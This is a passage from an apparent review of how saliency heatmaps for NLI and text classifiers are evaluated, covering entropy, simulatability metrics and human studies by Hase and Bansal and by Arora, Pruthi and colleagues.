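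Sun and colleagues measured complexity as the entropy of the scores, which is low if a few items have most of the weight. For example, four equal scores have an entropy of 1.39, while two equal scores and two zeros have an entropy of 0.69. Span pairs and single words usually had lower entropy than word pairs, so Sun and colleagues infer that they may be easier to understand. But low entropy doesn't guarantee that a heatmap is useful, since one with all its weight on the full stop would have an entropy of zero.

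The paper's last test measures simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. The observer here was another neural network, trained to predict the original model's labels from inputs in which symbols marked the top words or spans. For BERT on SNLI, its F1 was 84.7 without explanations and 88.9 with span pairs from integrated gradients. Span pairs helped most in 9 of the 12 comparisons. According to the paper's text, their largest gain was 7.9 points, for BART on SNLI with Shapley values, but single words gained 8.3 points in the same setting. The results also depended on the format. When the explanation was appended as text instead, single words from integrated gradients scored 88.4 for BERT on SNLI, compared with 88.2 for span pairs.

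The main problem is that the network also saw explanations at test time. The choice of highlighted words can reveal the label, although Sun and colleagues argue that highlights add no information because their words are already in the input. A useless method that marked the first word for entailment, the second for neutral and the third for contradiction would let the network predict every label perfectly.

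It is also unclear how well such a network can substitute for a person. Sun and colleagues cite work by Danish Pruthi and others as evidence of a correlation with human studies. Yet Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) discussed an earlier version of that work in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* and wrote that, as far as they knew, no automated metric had been shown to correlate with any human measure of explanation quality.

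### Can people predict the model?

The following studies tested people, but on tasks other than NLI. Hase and Bansal (2020) recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics for *Evaluating Explainable AI*. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again. In the other test, they saw an input with the model's prediction and predicted its output on an altered version, before and after seeing an explanation of the original. The model got half the inputs wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer.

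On film-review sentiment, the students were right 62.7% of the time before seeing explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 point and Anchors by 1.7, but none of the five methods produced a significant gain. The 95% confidence interval for LIME was about 10 points either way, so a useful effect is still possible. When the task was to predict income from a table of personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points, a significant gain. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them, which is another reason not to judge heatmaps by how convincing people find them.

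People may also accept a meaningless heatmap. *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022) reports a survey experiment in which participants often agreed that randomised explanations justified a text model's prediction. The paper suggests that they may have imagined links between the highlighted words and the prediction. This could easily happen in NLI, where a reader can usually find some relation between a word in one sentence and a word in the other.

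### Can people change the prediction?

Arora and colleagues thought that predicting a model's output might be too hard after a few examples, so they also asked participants to change that output. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People do this correctly only about 60% of the time, while BERT's accuracy is 89.8%. Participants guessed the model's answer, then edited the review to lower the model's confidence without altering the experience it described. They could watch the prediction change as they typed. Participants saw highlights during training but not during testing, because the highlights could have revealed the model's answer.

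Neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped participants predict BERT's answers or lower its confidence on the test reviews. The participants hadn't ignored the highlights, since over 40% of all edits fell on highlighted text. A simple linear model trained to imitate BERT, together with a list of the linear model's strongest words, did help them lower BERT's confidence. The linear model gave each word one fixed weight across all reviews.

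This may be because a heatmap explains one prediction, so readers have to work out which parts of it apply to the next, whereas a list of cue words gives them general patterns directly. For SNLI, such a list might include *nobody* and *sleeping* as cues for contradiction and *outdoors* as a cue for entailment, associations that earlier research found in the data. The list would help someone predict the output of a model that relies on those words, but it can't describe how a model compares two sentences, because the effect of *sleeping* then depends on the premise.

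Han and colleagues suspected that word scores are more useful for sentiment than for NLI. If so, the lack of a clear benefit on film reviews is discouraging for NLI. Arora and colleagues' procedure would still suit NLI well. Participants could edit only the premise and try to change the model's prediction from contradiction to entailment. If they had learned from heatmaps that the model ignores the premise, they should predict that none of their edits will work.
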